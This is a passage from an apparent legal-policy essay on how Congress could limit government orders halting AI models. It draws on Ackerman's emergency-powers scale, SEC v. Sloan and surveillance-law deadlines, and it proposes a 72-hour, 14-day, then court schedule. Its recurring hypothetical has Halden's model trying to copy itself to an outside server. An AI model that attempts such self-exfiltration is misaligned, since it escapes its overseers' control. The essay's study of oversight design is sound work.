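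If Congress used this scale for halts, Democrats, with their 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, could approve the first two months of the Halden order by themselves. They would need four Republican votes for the next renewal, 14 for the one after that and 24 from the seventh month on. A halt could last long only if most members of both parties supported it, which would make it hard for one party to keep a company closed out of spite.

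David Cole, another law professor, objected mainly to the powers Ackerman would have given the government during an emergency, which included detaining people without evidence against them as individuals. Cole thought this was wrong however many legislators voted for it, and he trusted courts more than Ackerman did. His objection also has some force for AI, because a vote by 80 senators for a halt would not show that Halden's model had tried to escape.

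Ackerman argued in *This Is Not a War* (2004), a reply to his critics, that treating terrorism as a war threatened a broad and permanent loss of rights. He reasoned that governments will claim special powers after an attack anyway, so it is safer to give them powers that expire.

The rising scale also suits AI less well because Ackerman expected the danger from a terrorist attack, or at least the case for special powers, to weaken over the months. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is as dangerous in the seventh month as in the first, unless its developer fixes it or defences improve. Under Ackerman's scale, 21 senators could then restart the model. Congress could instead raise the standard of proof over time, so that suspicion is enough for the first few days but a judge later requires convincing evidence.

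Congress can take part in confirming halts despite the *Chadha* ruling, which stops one house from cancelling an order by its own vote. If the statute makes every halt expire on a fixed day, Congress does not have to cancel anything, and extending a halt would require a new law signed by the President. US national emergencies also expire after a year, but the President can renew them without a vote in Congress. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10132* (2026) lists a House bill introduced in August that would provide for congressional approval of emergency declarations. It was still in committee.

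### What a few days' halt costs

Developers save copies of a partly trained model at intervals, so they can usually resume a training run from the last copy. The main cost of a short halt is therefore idle hardware. If Halden trains on 100,000 chips at an illustrative $2 an hour each, a halt costs $4.8 million a day, $14.4 million for 72 hours and $81.6 million for 17 days. Halden would lose less if it could use the chips for other lawful work. If an order cut the power without warning, Halden would also lose any training done since the last saved copy. The law could let Halden save its work first, unless the government is worried about the saving itself.

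When a model already on sale is halted, customers bear much of the harm. A company with a second supplier might hardly notice a one-day outage, while one that has built its security monitoring around the model could be exposed within the hour. Some customers would also leave for good after a few days, so a wrongful halt can do the developer lasting damage even if it ends on time. This is a reason to let a first order last longer for an unreleased model than for one on sale.

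A three-day halt in an ordinary month might be a nuisance to Halden, but one during a product launch or a sale of shares could cost it far more than the idle chips would. An official who wanted to hurt the company could choose such a time.

### Do confirmers defer to an order already in force?

A nervous official tends to refuse a halt that needs approval before it starts, but to confirm one that is already in effect. If the Director refuses beforehand, nothing changes. Once the halt has started, refusing means that a suspected model runs again on Monday night, and if it then causes a disaster, people will remember who let it restart.

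Other pressures work in the opposite direction. By Monday the Director will have heard from Halden and angry customers, and had more time to read the logs. But stopping the model removes one source of evidence, because officials can no longer watch what it does.

British data could in principle show whether judges are more lenient with warrants that are already in effect, but judges refuse too few warrants to tell. If they refused urgent warrants at the overall rate for interception and hacking, there would be only about one refusal a year among the 829 urgent warrants. Detecting even a large difference would take many years of data.

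In the earlier worked example, an official backs 30 percent of unwarranted halts. If the Director backs 60 percent because the order is already in force, twice as many unwarranted halts will survive the review. Congress could reduce this effect by requiring a new written finding based on the evidence available on the day of confirmation, and by asking the Director whether the order would have been justified if the model were still running. A reviewer with a separate source of information would probably help more than either measure.

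### Repeated orders and longer deadlines

A short time limit on a halt offers little protection if an official can issue the same order again. U.S. law allowed the SEC to suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten days. Starting in April 1975, the SEC issued 37 consecutive orders against Canadian Javelin, a company it suspected of misleading investors, and suspended trading for just over a year. An earlier series of orders against the company had lasted almost 14 months.

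Sloan, a shareholder with 13 shares, sued. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Sloan* that a suspension could last at most ten days for any single set of circumstances, according to the opinion published by Justia. The SEC could issue a second order if it discovered a second scheme, but it could not keep renewing a suspension every ten days because of the first. The Court called even a ten-day suspension "an awesome power with a potentially devastating impact". Justice Blackmun's concurrence, in Cetient's copy of *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Sloan*, agreed with the result but was less sure that Congress had ruled out every use of successive orders.

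The ruling came two years after the last order ended. Each order ended before a court could review it, and a 72-hour halt would too, so Halden needs a limit its lawyers can apply without waiting for a judge.

Suppose the Director refuses to confirm the first order, and on Tuesday night the Commerce Secretary issues another, citing a different log file from the same weekend. If the Secretary did this a day after each refusal, the model would be off for three days out of every four. The Secretary might also halt training first and internal use afterwards, and claim these were separate orders. A law could prevent both by applying the limit to each model instead of each order. After one unconfirmed halt, any new halt of the same model within, say, 90 days would need the Director's agreement in advance, which would slow a warranted second halt but still allow it.

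Congress can also weaken the limit. The surveillance law it passed in 1978 gave the Attorney General 24 hours to get a judge's approval. Congress raised this to 72 hours after the September 11 attacks and to seven days in 2008. According to a House of Representatives report (2001), lawmakers considered a similar change for SEC emergency orders two months after the attacks, from 10 business days to 30, with a possible total of 90 calendar days. The limits that later became law were shorter. Some of these extensions may have been sensible, since judges and lawyers need time. But after the next crisis, Congress could extend the limit on a first order from three days to three weeks.

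### A schedule of 72 hours, 14 days and a court

A schedule can combine these pieces by requiring more approval the longer a halt lasts. For example, the Commerce Secretary could stop a model for 72 hours without anyone else's approval. The Director of National Intelligence would have to agree to keep it off for another 14 days. After day 17, the halt would end unless a federal judge approved it or Congress passed a law to extend it.

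Surveillance law already allows action before approval when a foreign target enters the United States. If losing track of the person would risk death or serious injury, the head of an intelligence agency can continue the surveillance for up to 72 hours. The Attorney General can then authorise it for up to seven days, after which the government needs a judge's approval.

#### A warranted order

Suppose Halden's model really did try to copy itself to an outside server. The Secretary signs the order at 9 p.m. on Friday and records the reasons, and Halden stops the model. On Saturday government testers examine the logs. On Sunday the Director's staff learn that someone rented the server with a stolen identity. The Director confirms the order on Monday afternoon, a few hours before it would have lapsed.

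The government now has two weeks to prepare for court. It applies to the judge in the first week, which leaves Halden time to reply and the judge time to hear both sides' experts. The judge approves the halt, which lasts until Halden shows that it has fixed the problem.

The order could fail at the first deadline. If the server's owner is still unknown on Monday, a careful Director might refuse to sign, and the model would run again even though the danger was real. The Director would only have to withhold a signature, as the Treasury Secretary did in the lending dispute of November 2020. Halden could make a refusal more likely by handing over its logs slowly. The law should pause the deadline while a company withholds evidence the government has requested. It could also let the Secretary extend a block on outgoing transfers by a week.

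#### An abusive order

Now suppose the logs show an obvious backup error, and the Secretary wants to punish Halden because its chief executive has criticised the President. The Secretary signs the same order on the Friday before a product launch. The Director reads the logs and refuses on Monday. Halden gets its model back after three days but has missed the launch.

The schedule limits this abuse but does not prevent it. The Secretary would face questions from Congress about the written reasons and could not halt the model again soon without the Director's agreement. But Halden's rivals and their lobbyists would still have seen that a company that annoys the government can have its model halted. A Secretary could also privately threaten a three-day halt to win a concession, and there would be no order for anyone to review.

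If the President supports the abuse, the Director may confirm the order or be fired for refusing. Halden then stays closed for 17 days, until the case reaches somebody the President cannot dismiss. The June order against Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. Under this schedule, it would have ended after three days unless a second official agreed to it, and would have needed a judge or an act of Congress only for the last day.

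#### The price of acting first

The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Of 1,000 halt requests, 100 are warranted, and each official independently backs 90 percent of warranted halts and 30 percent of unwarranted ones. The table shows the outcomes of these requests up to day 17.

| Rule | Warranted halts that start | Wrongful halts that start | Total days of wrongful halt |
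|---|---|---|---|
| The Secretary alone for 17 days | 90 | 270 | 4,590 |
| Both officials must agree first | 81 | 81 | 1,377 |
| The Secretary for 72 hours, then both | 90 | 270 | 1,944 |

The schedule removes more than half of the days that companies would lose to wrongful halts if the Secretary acted alone. It adds 567 such days compared with asking both officials first, because 189 more companies lose three days each. In return, nine more warranted halts start, although they end after 72 hours, and the other 81 warranted halts start sooner.

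A halt that is approved afterwards may not start much sooner. With the response times used earlier, one official takes 4 hours on average and two working in parallel take 6. Whether those two hours matter depends on how fast the danger is growing. The Secretary should therefore have to state in the first order why the halt could not wait for the Director's answer, and Halden should be able to ask the Director to end the halt early if that reason turns out to be wrong.
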